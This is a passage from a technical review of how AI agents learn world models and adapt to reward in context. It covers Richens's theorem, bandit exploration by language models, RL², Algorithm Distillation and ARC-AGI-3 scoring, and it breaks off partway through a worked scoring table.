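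4. **Test.** The ideas disagree about what happens after the eighth move. The agent walks two squares to the doorway and pushes against the shut door twice.
5. **Use the result.** The door opens after the eighth move, as the timer program predicted. The agent goes through on the ninth move and reaches the goal on the twelfth. Turning back after the fourth move to take the long route would have brought it there on the twenty-fourth.

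The replay in step 3 can reject a program but cannot prove it correct, since a timer that changes its rhythm after the twentieth move would also pass. The record is strong evidence against a door that switches at random with probability 0.05 per move. The probability that such a door would switch only after the fourth and eighth of the first eight moves is $(0.95^3 \times 0.05)^2 \approx 0.002$.

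Zeng and colleagues assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, so a single wrong prediction shows that the program is wrong. The doors in Dang and Rawlinson's mazes switch at random, so a model of them has to give probabilities, and revising it means changing those probabilities. Six switches in 40 moves, for example, would be about 17 times as likely if the door switched with probability 0.15 as with probability 0.05, but a single switch would be very weak evidence for either value.

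### Richens's theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that any agent achieving a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of its environment. They prove that querying such an agent's policy is enough to work out approximately how its environment behaves. They therefore reject, for these agents, Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

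The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The agent sees the whole state.
- Every state can be reached from every other.
- The transition probabilities never change.

The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal along with its observations. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the door, push it, then return", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best chance any policy could have. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best policy for that goal.

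The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.3 when pushed, and the agent must push it ten times, returning to it whenever necessary. The agent bets with its first move. Moving left wins if the door opens at most $r$ times, and moving right wins if it opens more than $r$ times.

| $r$ | Chance of winning after moving left | Chance of winning after moving right | Best first move |
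|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left at $r = 3$. An observer who sees only the agent's first moves can conclude that the door opens about three times in ten. The same method works for every other transition.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but a limit on its failures also limits how far the switch can move. If the true probability of a transition is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat{p}$, then

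$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the sticky door, with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it meets that standard at about nine times the depth, its model must satisfy the same error bound. For a rare event with $p = 0.01$, the bound at $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.015, which is larger than $p$, so the agent's model could assign the event zero probability.

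Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. The method can therefore work even when agents fail at some goals, at least in an environment this small.

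### What the theorem leaves out

Richens and colleagues prove that a short-sighted agent, whose goals must be met immediately after its first action, needs no such model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. If pushing opens a door with probability 0.3 and pulling with probability 0.2, the agent pushes, but it would also push if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. Its choices therefore don't reveal the probabilities. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a world model in a one-shot reasoner such as HRM.

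Even for far-sighted agents, the theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. The agent might not use that information to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what it knows or believes. The Sokoban experiments provide a different type of evidence, because changing the plan inside the agent's network changed what the agent did.

The theorem also assumes that the environment never changes, so it doesn't cover how an agent revises its model. An agent could satisfy the theorem with a model fixed during training, then fail when the doors begin to behave differently. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt to argue that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. The agent must know which parts of the environment cause changes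 in others, and the transition probabilities alone usually don't determine this.

### Replies to the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act at random and may see only part of the state, as long as $\delta$ is below one half.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals for deterministic agents that see the whole state. A single bet in the original proof can combine many sequences. For example, the door can open three times out of ten in 120 different orders. His version needs only two sequences per goal. The agent might choose between the sticky door opening on one push and staying shut on $s$ pushes in a row. With $p = 0.3$, it chooses the run of failures when $s = 3$ (0.34 against 0.30) and the single opening when $s = 4$ (0.24 against 0.30). These two choices show that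 $p$ is between about 0.28 and 0.32. The error also shrinks faster with depth, roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The theorem's extension to partial observability shows little about what an agent must remember about a door it can no longer see. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. In his proof, the best policy makes one informed choice and then moves at random until it wins or loses, which works because the goals have no time limit. The goals also refer to the true state, so the agent can reach one without knowing it. If they referred to the agent's observations instead, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

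A post on the forum LessWrong, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about…*, asks what follows from a more ordinary task, in which an agent maximises one fixed reward that depends on the state. Its answer is that in almost every environment exactly one policy is optimal, and that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides

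$$|S| \log_2 |A| \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while the environment can have up to 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An agent trained on a single reward may still have learned much more than that, but its optimal behaviour doesn't prove it.

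The theorem's strength comes from the range of goals it requires. HRM-Agent navigates its mazes well, but nobody has shown that it could also win bets on how often a door will open.

### When good predictions come from a bad model

In a maze whose only door switches between open and closed with probability 0.05 per move, a model that always predicts no change is right about the next move 95% of the time. But it also assigns probability 1 to an open door being open six moves later, when the true probability is 0.77. Scoring one prediction at a time would barely reveal this error. Measuring reward might not reveal it either, because an agent can get a high reward by memorising good moves.

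*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates learning from testing. In its procedure, WorldTest, an agent first explores an environment without a reward or a time limit, and may reset it at any time. The agent is told what type of test will follow, but not the details. It then has to act in a changed version of the environment or pursue a new goal.

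AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of plant growth. Chance affects what happens in 17 of them. Each world comes with three tests:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing part of the last image from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes while the agent is acting, and it must report when. A late answer earns partial credit, and one that comes too early earns nothing.
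- In planning, the agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

For the maze with the timed door, change detection could mean noticing that the door now switches every six moves instead of every four. An agent can do this only if it has learned the old timing and keeps comparing it with what it sees.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than the models in all 43 worlds and on all three types of test. They came close to the best possible scores, while the models often failed. Spending more on computation didn't reliably help, as scores rose steadily with the models' cost per problem in only 25 of the worlds.

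Their scoring makes this gap look larger than it is. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, chosen to represent someone making an effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, that score is perfect even if only five of the 20 people succeed, while each model had a single attempt. The models are also more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to how newer ones would do.

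The differences in behaviour are more informative than the scores. Of the distinct actions that people tried while exploring, 12.5% were resets and 12.5% were deliberate pauses. For every model, resets and pauses together made up less than 7%. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a good way to test whether an effect is reliable. The models did this far less. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people use resets as experiments, but acknowledge that they have not shown that resets cause the better scores.

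The models also had trouble revising their rules. In masked-frame prediction, some identified observations that contradicted the rules they had inferred earlier, but still relied on those rules.

### How two language models misread unfamiliar games

ARC Prize found similar problems when models played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had coding agents compare it with the model's written reasoning. People then checked the findings by hand.

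The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how to use it to solve the level. In one game, Opus identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that the solution was to turn the container the right way and then dip it. In terms of the cycle in the maze, the model could predict the next observation but couldn't use its predictions to plan.

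The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining the features of a key as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. Prior knowledge of games can suggest good first guesses, but here the models used their actions to test rules from the wrong game.

Sometimes a model won a level without understanding why. A win is weak evidence for a world model if a wrong model would also have won. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was wrong, but the level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept its theory and never recovered.

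Opus and GPT-5.5 tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and sometimes named the right one, but didn't commit to it. This comparison is less certain than the examples, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test and ARC Prize had to use a separate setup to obtain it. Written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of why a model chose an action.

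### Programs as models of unknown games

If models don't test their theories, requiring them to write those theories as code might help. Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness does this, and gives the model tools to check its program against past observations and to use the program to search for a plan. As in the maze example, the harness stops a plan at the first wrong prediction.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They measured relative human action efficiency (RHAE), which combines the number of levels completed with the number of actions used relative to first-time human players. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. Three other configurations gained 34 to 41 percentage points.

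They removed one part at a time to find out which mattered, and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games that had taken people the most actions.

| Part removed | RHAE | Example of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | |
| The program (the agent described the rules in prose) | 58.8% | The agent kept revisiting its rules for joining pieces, and one level took 1,219 actions instead of 279. |
| Checks against past observations | 62.3% | A change that helped on the current level cut the program's agreement with the past from 97.7% to 65.2%. |
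| Search inside the program | 59.2% | The program was accurate, but the agent planned by hand and used 233 actions instead of 65. |
| Stopping at the first wrong prediction | 52.4% | The agent continued for 42 actions after a mismatch and ran out of energy. |

Zeng and colleagues removed one part of the agent at a time and found that every part helped. Stopping at a wrong prediction helped most. Without this check, the agent took 58% of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had already failed. Removing single parts doesn't show how well any of them would work alone.

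Rodionov compared four versions of an agent, each adding to the one before. The first had to describe the game only in words. The second also had to maintain an executable model, and the third received regular prompts to simplify that model. The fourth also had to make the program reproduce past observations exactly, and received templates and checking tools to do so. All four could run code at any time. Each played the 25 public games once per setting, and the table shows RHAE in percent.

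| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Executable model | Plus simplification | Plus verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

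Requiring the agent to write a program made it worse in three of the four settings Rodionov tested. Adding simplification then helped in all but the weakest setting, perhaps because rewriting a half-formed theory can damage it. The version with verification always scored highest, sometimes by less than a point, but Rodionov added verification and templates together, so either could explain the gain. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version with verification also used more than three times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the agent that used only words. A stronger model or more reasoning often made a larger difference than any of these additions.

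These results seem to conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model tested in both studies. At maximum effort, it scored 62.3% in Zeng and colleagues' ordinary coding harness, 96.7% in Schema and 96.0% with Rodionov's words-only agent. At extra-high effort, the scores were 57.4%, 91.8% and 92.3%. Rodionov's simplest agent still had to write down its theory of the game, and after repeated failures the harness prompted it to look for what it had overlooked. For a strong model, these steps may provide most of the benefit that Schema gets from programs. The comparison is rough, since the harnesses differ in many details and single runs vary a lot. Opus 4.8, the model in Schema's ablation, may also need the program more than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

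Neither study shows how well these agents would model unpublished games. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the ARC-AGI-3 games and may have learned about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but a model could still recognise a game from its images. It would then be remembering some of the rules it appears to discover.

Zeng and colleagues also used DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules that appeared in August 2026, so the games had less time to enter training data. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives in a basic harness, compared with 19 wins and 34 lives lost in Schema. Schema raised wins from 16 to 20 at high effort and from 19 to 21 at maximum effort. As in Rodionov's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness helped less as the model reasoned more, though the model also had fewer games left to win.

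## Adapting to reward by changing weights or using context

An agent can respond to reward without predicting anything about its environment. "Learning from reward" can mean three different things, and the maze with a door helps distinguish them. Suppose the walker has just lost many moves waiting at a shut door.

If reward changed the walker's weights only during training, as with HRM-Agent, the walker will wait just as long on its next trip despite this loss, and it will keep any mistaken goal it learned in training. If a training algorithm keeps running while the walker acts, each loss shifts the weights a little, and the walker gradually learns to prefer the long route. If the weights are fixed but the walker's input includes a record of earlier trips and their rewards, it can take the long route on the next trip.

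| Process | Policy at step $t$ | What a reward changes in use | After someone clears the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reward, then fixed weights | $\pi_\theta(a \mid o_t)$ | Nothing | The agent behaves as before. |
| Weights that keep changing | $\pi_{\theta_t}(a \mid o_t)$ | The weights $\theta_t$ | The agent keeps what it learned. |
| Adapting in context | $\pi_\theta(a \mid o_t, C_t)$ | The context $C_t$ | The agent loses what it learned. |

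*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "in-weights" learning, which changes the weights, from "in-context" learning, which changes only the context. One model can do both. HRM's test-time training also changes weights, but it learns from correct answers instead of reward.

Learning by changing weights usually takes a lot of experience. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted that the best Atari-playing programs of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play per game, while a human player needed two hours. They wanted a network that could adapt as quickly as a person, using what it had learned from earlier tasks.

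### Two options and the cost of not exploring

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and sees only the result of the option it picks. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine.

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and option B does so with probability 0.6. A greedy learner tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward. With probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, A gives a reward on its first try and B doesn't. The learner then never tries B again, because B's average is 0 and A's will always be above 0. Each later choice earns $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ less reward on average than choosing B would.

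The full risk is higher than 0.16 because the first two tries can also tie. Both options fail with probability 0.24. If the learner breaks ties at random, A then gives the first reward in 40% of these cases, which adds about 0.10. Ties in which both options give a reward add a little more.

The greedy learner doesn't explore. Exploration means choosing an option that currently looks worse in order to learn more about it. Regret measures what an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tries to improve exploration in language models without training them, gives the standard formula for $T$ choices:

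$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option chosen at step $t$. Over 100 choices, picking at random gives a regret of 10. A greedy run that chooses only A after the first two tries has a regret of 19.8, almost twice as much. Exploration also adds regret, 0.2 for every further try of A, so a good learner explores less as it becomes more certain.

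The Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm does this by adding a bonus to each option's average $\hat{\mu}_i$. The bonus shrinks as the number of tries $N_i$ grows:

$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{N_i}}$$

Suppose after ten choices A has paid four times in nine tries and B has failed in its only try. With $c = 1$, A scores about 1.16 and B about 2.15, so UCB tries B again. Another standard method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible payout for each option given the results so far and picks the option with the highest draw.

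### RL² and learning in the hidden state

People designed UCB and Thompson sampling by hand. Duan and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network to become such an algorithm. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which training on many tasks teaches a model to adapt quickly to a new one. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random task, such as a bandit with new payout probabilities, and reset the network's hidden state (its latent state).
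2. At every step, give the network the new observation together with its last action, the reward for that action, and a signal if the episode has ended.
3. When an episode ends, start another on the same task and keep the hidden state.
4. After a set number of episodes, go back to step 1.
5. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that the total reward over all the episodes on a task goes up.

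Exploration is useful under this objective because an action that lowers reward in the first episode can lead to higher reward in later ones. The 2026 survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* calls the weight updates slow learning and the changes in the hidden state fast adaptation. In the two-option example, the trained weights would contain a general rule about when to try the other option again, while the hidden state would record the rewards from A and B so far.

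On bandit problems with 100 choices among five options, the trained network earned an average total reward of 78.7. Random choice earned 49.9, the greedy method 74.8, and the Gittins index, a method with strong theoretical guarantees, 78.3. Every test used new reward probabilities, and only the rewards distinguished one option from another, so the network could have beaten random choice only by using the rewards it received.

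The network did less well on the hardest setting, with 50 options and 500 choices, where it earned a reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network can therefore represent a better strategy than the one that slow reinforcement learning found.

The network also had to find a target in mazes it saw through a first-person camera. Successful trips took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, in the same maze, so the network must have kept some memory between episodes. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the network had also seen the walls and the target. It also comes from the best of several training runs, which differed greatly.

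### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin and colleagues reached a similar result in 2022 without training their network by reward. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved each full learning history, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. Then they trained a Transformer to predict the next action in these histories:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

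For task $n$, $h_{t-1}$ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards, and can span several episodes. The learner that produced this history keeps improving, so the Transformer best predicts the learner's next action if it infers how good the learner is now and how it is improving. On a new task, the Transformer starts with an empty context and adds its own results as it acts, while its weights stay fixed.

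One test environment, Dark Room, is a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows its own position but can find the goal only through the reward for reaching it. The Transformer learned to find the goal over repeated episodes and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated, although that algorithm eventually performed slightly better. Improvement first appeared with a context of about one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

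For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained another Transformer only on records of experts, which also included rewards but showed no improvement. This model failed to explore or learn in most environments. When they gave both models a half-trained agent's record to start from, the expert-trained model mostly continued at that level, while the first model improved until it was nearly optimal. So seeing rewards is not enough for a model to adapt to them, and in this method the ability comes from training on records of improvement.

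Another test used bandits with ten options. The odd-numbered options were the good ones 95% of the time in training, but in testing the even-numbered ones were. A model that had only learned to prefer odd numbers would have failed, but the Transformer did nearly as well as UCB. A network trained with RL² learned the usual bandits but did less well on the reversed ones.

The method's main limitation is context length. Several episodes have to fit in the context, and episodes in most environments of practical interest are long.

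### Whether language models explore

A general language model doesn't go through either kind of training, but a prompt can still list its past actions and their rewards. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In their harder bandit, the model chose among five buttons 100 times. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, as in the two-option example but with three more bad options.

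Total reward was too noisy to compare methods after 100 choices. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, although it stopped choosing the best button in half of its runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, which are runs in which the method never picks the best button in the second half. These made up 2% of runs for UCB, 48% for the greedy method, and 50% for GPT-4 with the basic prompt.

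The only configuration that worked well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often each button had been pressed and how much reward it had given. In a longer test with 200 choices and 40 runs, its suffix failure rate was 3%, compared with 12% when it received the raw history instead. The experimenters' code produced the summary, so the success was partly due to that code. Two other configurations avoided suffix failures only because they kept pressing all the buttons about equally often, which is also a poor strategy.

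In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such failures in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Given ten options and 50 choices, the model with 2 billion parameters tried only 40% of the options, and those with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten choices, then settled on the best option they had found.

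The smallest model also tended to copy repeated actions. If its history repeated one action many times, it chose that action 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time but was still greedy.

The largest model could calculate which option to choose but often didn't choose it. When it had to write out the upper confidence bound (UCB) calculation before each choice, it identified the right option in 87% of cases. In those cases, it picked the best option among those it had already tried 58% of the time, and the option its calculation favoured only 21% of the time.

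Having the models try every option once at the start helped more than any other change and brought the largest model close to UCB. These models can evidently use reward information quite well once they have it, but they explore too little to get it.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller models by reward on many bandits, with past choices and rewards in the context. This is close to RL², except that the network starts as a language model. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12% more of the options, and its regret fell. Adding a reward for trying new options during training raised the share of options it tried from 50% to 70%. Training by reward can therefore make a model better at adapting to reward, but only if exploration earns reward during training, either directly or through later gains.

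Trying more options isn't always better, however. With 20 options and only 50 choices, some of the models had less regret than UCB, because UCB had too little time to benefit from its exploration. The Gemma models are also small by current standards.

Newer models can still rely heavily on what an option's name suggests. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compares bandits whose option names point to the best option with bandits whose option names are misleading. The table shows results after nine turns with three options. Regret is normalised so that 0 means no loss.

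| Model | Regret, helpful names | Options tried | Regret, misleading names | Options tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 2.8 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

With helpful names, Qwen had no regret because it picked the right option at once and never tried another. With misleading names, it usually stayed with a bad option. Gemini tried nearly every option in both cases, which gave it slightly more regret than Qwen when the names were helpful and much less when they were misleading. With five options and misleading names, its regret rose to 0.60. These are small or inexpensive models, so the largest ones may explore more.

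### How to test whether reward matters

Qwen's perfect score shows that an agent can do well without using reward. Experimenters can test whether an agent uses reward by changing the rewards it sees while leaving the environment unchanged. The table gives the predicted long-run average of the real payout per choice in the two-option example.

| Rewards shown to the learner | Uses the rewards | Ignores them and picks at random | Ignores them and likes the name "B" |
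|---|---|---|---|
| True | near 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Flipped (1 shown as 0, and 0 as 1) | near 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Shuffled or withheld | about 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

When rewards are true, a learner that uses them looks the same as one that happens to favor the correct option's name. Flipping the rewards distinguishes the two most clearly, because a learner that uses them should then do worse than chance. Laskin and colleagues' reversed bandit instead kept the rewards true and moved the good options, so a learner that used reward should still have succeeded, and the Transformer did.

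### The case that language models learn from reward

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that reinforcement learning emerges in language models during inference. Their method repeatedly prompts a model with all its earlier attempts and their scores, alternating between instructions to try something different and to build on the best attempts. They tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the puzzles at least once within 50 rounds, compared with 49% for 50 independent attempts, even with a perfect checker to pick the best one.

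GPT-4.1 also produced the scores in this game, so this was still one-shot reasoning. The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 mini in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments in which the environment gives the rewards. Their method did about 20% better there than methods that had the model write comments on its failures.

The controls in this study are weaker than its main results. Performance fell when Song and colleagues replaced every reward with 0, but in the Game of 24 a score of 0 means that 24 is out of reach, so the model was receiving false information as well as less of it. They also removed the rewards altogether, but in that test they asked only for different answers, not better ones, so the change in instructions could explain some of the drop.

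Attention heads control which earlier text a model draws on. In Qwen3-32B, 29% of the heads examined responded differently to attempts with high and low rewards, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the model registers the rewards, but it doesn't show that they improve its next attempt.

### Flipped, random and missing rewards

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls. They had Qwen-3.5-9B repeat 40 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and from ScienceWorld, with its past attempts in the prompt. The rewards next to these attempts were true, flipped, random or missing.

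In all four conditions, the model did better than when it saw no past attempts. Random and missing rewards made almost no difference, and flipped ones lowered the programming scores slightly. Flipped rewards did not badly hurt performance in ScienceWorld, even though the prompt included instructions to imitate high-reward attempts and avoid low-reward ones.

In the next experiment, six models received the same five past attempts at each programming task, and only the rewards varied. A result counted as reward-sensitive if true rewards beat flipped rewards, random rewards and no memory. Of the 360 combinations of task and model, only 14 passed this test, 133 improved without passing it, and 213 did not improve.

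The count of 14 probably understates the importance of reward. If reward had no effect and the three reward conditions never tied, true rewards would still come first in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or 49. Ties were therefore probably common, and a tie counts as insensitive to reward even if the model solved the task in every condition.

A more precise test measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B wrote the same program again.

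| What the model saw | Worst past attempt repeated | Best past attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No past attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Past attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| That attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Reward changes the model's behaviour in the direction expected from reinforcement learning. With true rewards, the model repeats its best attempt more often and its worst less often, and flipping the rewards reverses both effects. But the model is still more than three times as likely to write its worst program after seeing it as it would be without seeing it. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raises its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, far more than any reward does.

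Shuffling the lines of past programs barely changed the average score (0.243 compared with 0.245), but using programs from a different task cut it to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates what it sees, as language models are known to do with examples in a prompt. They also conclude that this resembles ordinary in-context learning more than reinforcement learning.

Kwon and colleagues' conclusion fits these tasks better than it fits bandits. A programming task specifies what to write, so the reward adds little that the model couldn't work out from the task, whereas in a bandit the reward is the only useful information. The result also applies only to models that see their raw past attempts. They did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters, or networks trained specifically to adapt in context.

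Even those networks may learn some things from experience without relying on reward. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes an experiment in which such a Transformer explored grids and branching mazes with all rewards in its context set to zero. The main difference in its latent states was that true rewards sometimes moved the representation of the rewarded place further from those of other places. This comparison provides little information about how the agent's choices would change.

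The two language-model studies conflict most directly on ScienceWorld, where Song and colleagues report that removing reward hurts performance and Kwon and colleagues find that it makes little difference. The two groups used different models, and Song and colleagues plotted the best result so far, while Kwon and colleagues scored each new attempt. Neither group flipped the rewards for a large model on a task where the model could learn the right choice only from reward.

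## Interactive benchmarks and what their scores measure

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, requires several abilities at once, whereas bandit problems and prediction tests examine one at a time. It consists of small video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, every action the player takes to do this counts toward the score, including exploratory ones.

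### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. Every game offers some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on any square. After each action, the player receives the new grid, which ARC Prize calls a frame, or a short series of frames if something moves across the screen. Nothing changes between actions, however long the player thinks.

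Later levels add new mechanics and keep the old ones. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version of a game called ls20. On the first level, the player moves around a map and has to change the shape of a key so that it opens the exit. The second level adds pellets that refill a limited supply of steps, and the third gives the key a colour as well as a shape. By the eighth, the player sees only part of the map. The only sign of success is that the next level begins, so the player gets no confirmation that any single move was good.

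The designers tried to keep outside knowledge from helping. The games rely on ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the notion that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that the games differ from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

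ARC Prize's benchmark has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models through their makers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have deliberately different mechanics. ARC Prize leaves public-game scores off its official leaderboard because anyone can tune a system to games they have seen. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

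### The human baseline

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

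The testers had one attempt at each game and about 20 minutes to finish it. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they used and takes the upper median as the baseline. If four or five people finished, the baseline is the third-best result. People who gave up don't count, so on a hard level the baseline describes the stronger players. A different person can set the baseline on each level, so a score of 100% doesn't correspond to any one person's performance.

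### Scoring a game by hand

Suppose an agent finishes level $l$ in $a_l$ actions and the human baseline is $h_l$. The score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

An unfinished level scores 0. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent finishes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

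The relative human action efficiency (RHAE) is the average of $E$ over all games. Each level is weighted by its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit for a level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 prevents an agent from making up for failures on other levels by finding an extreme shortcut on one. The first fraction in $E$ also helps prevent this by capping the game's score at the weighted share of levels finished.

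Here is a five-level game in which the agent gets stuck on the last level:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
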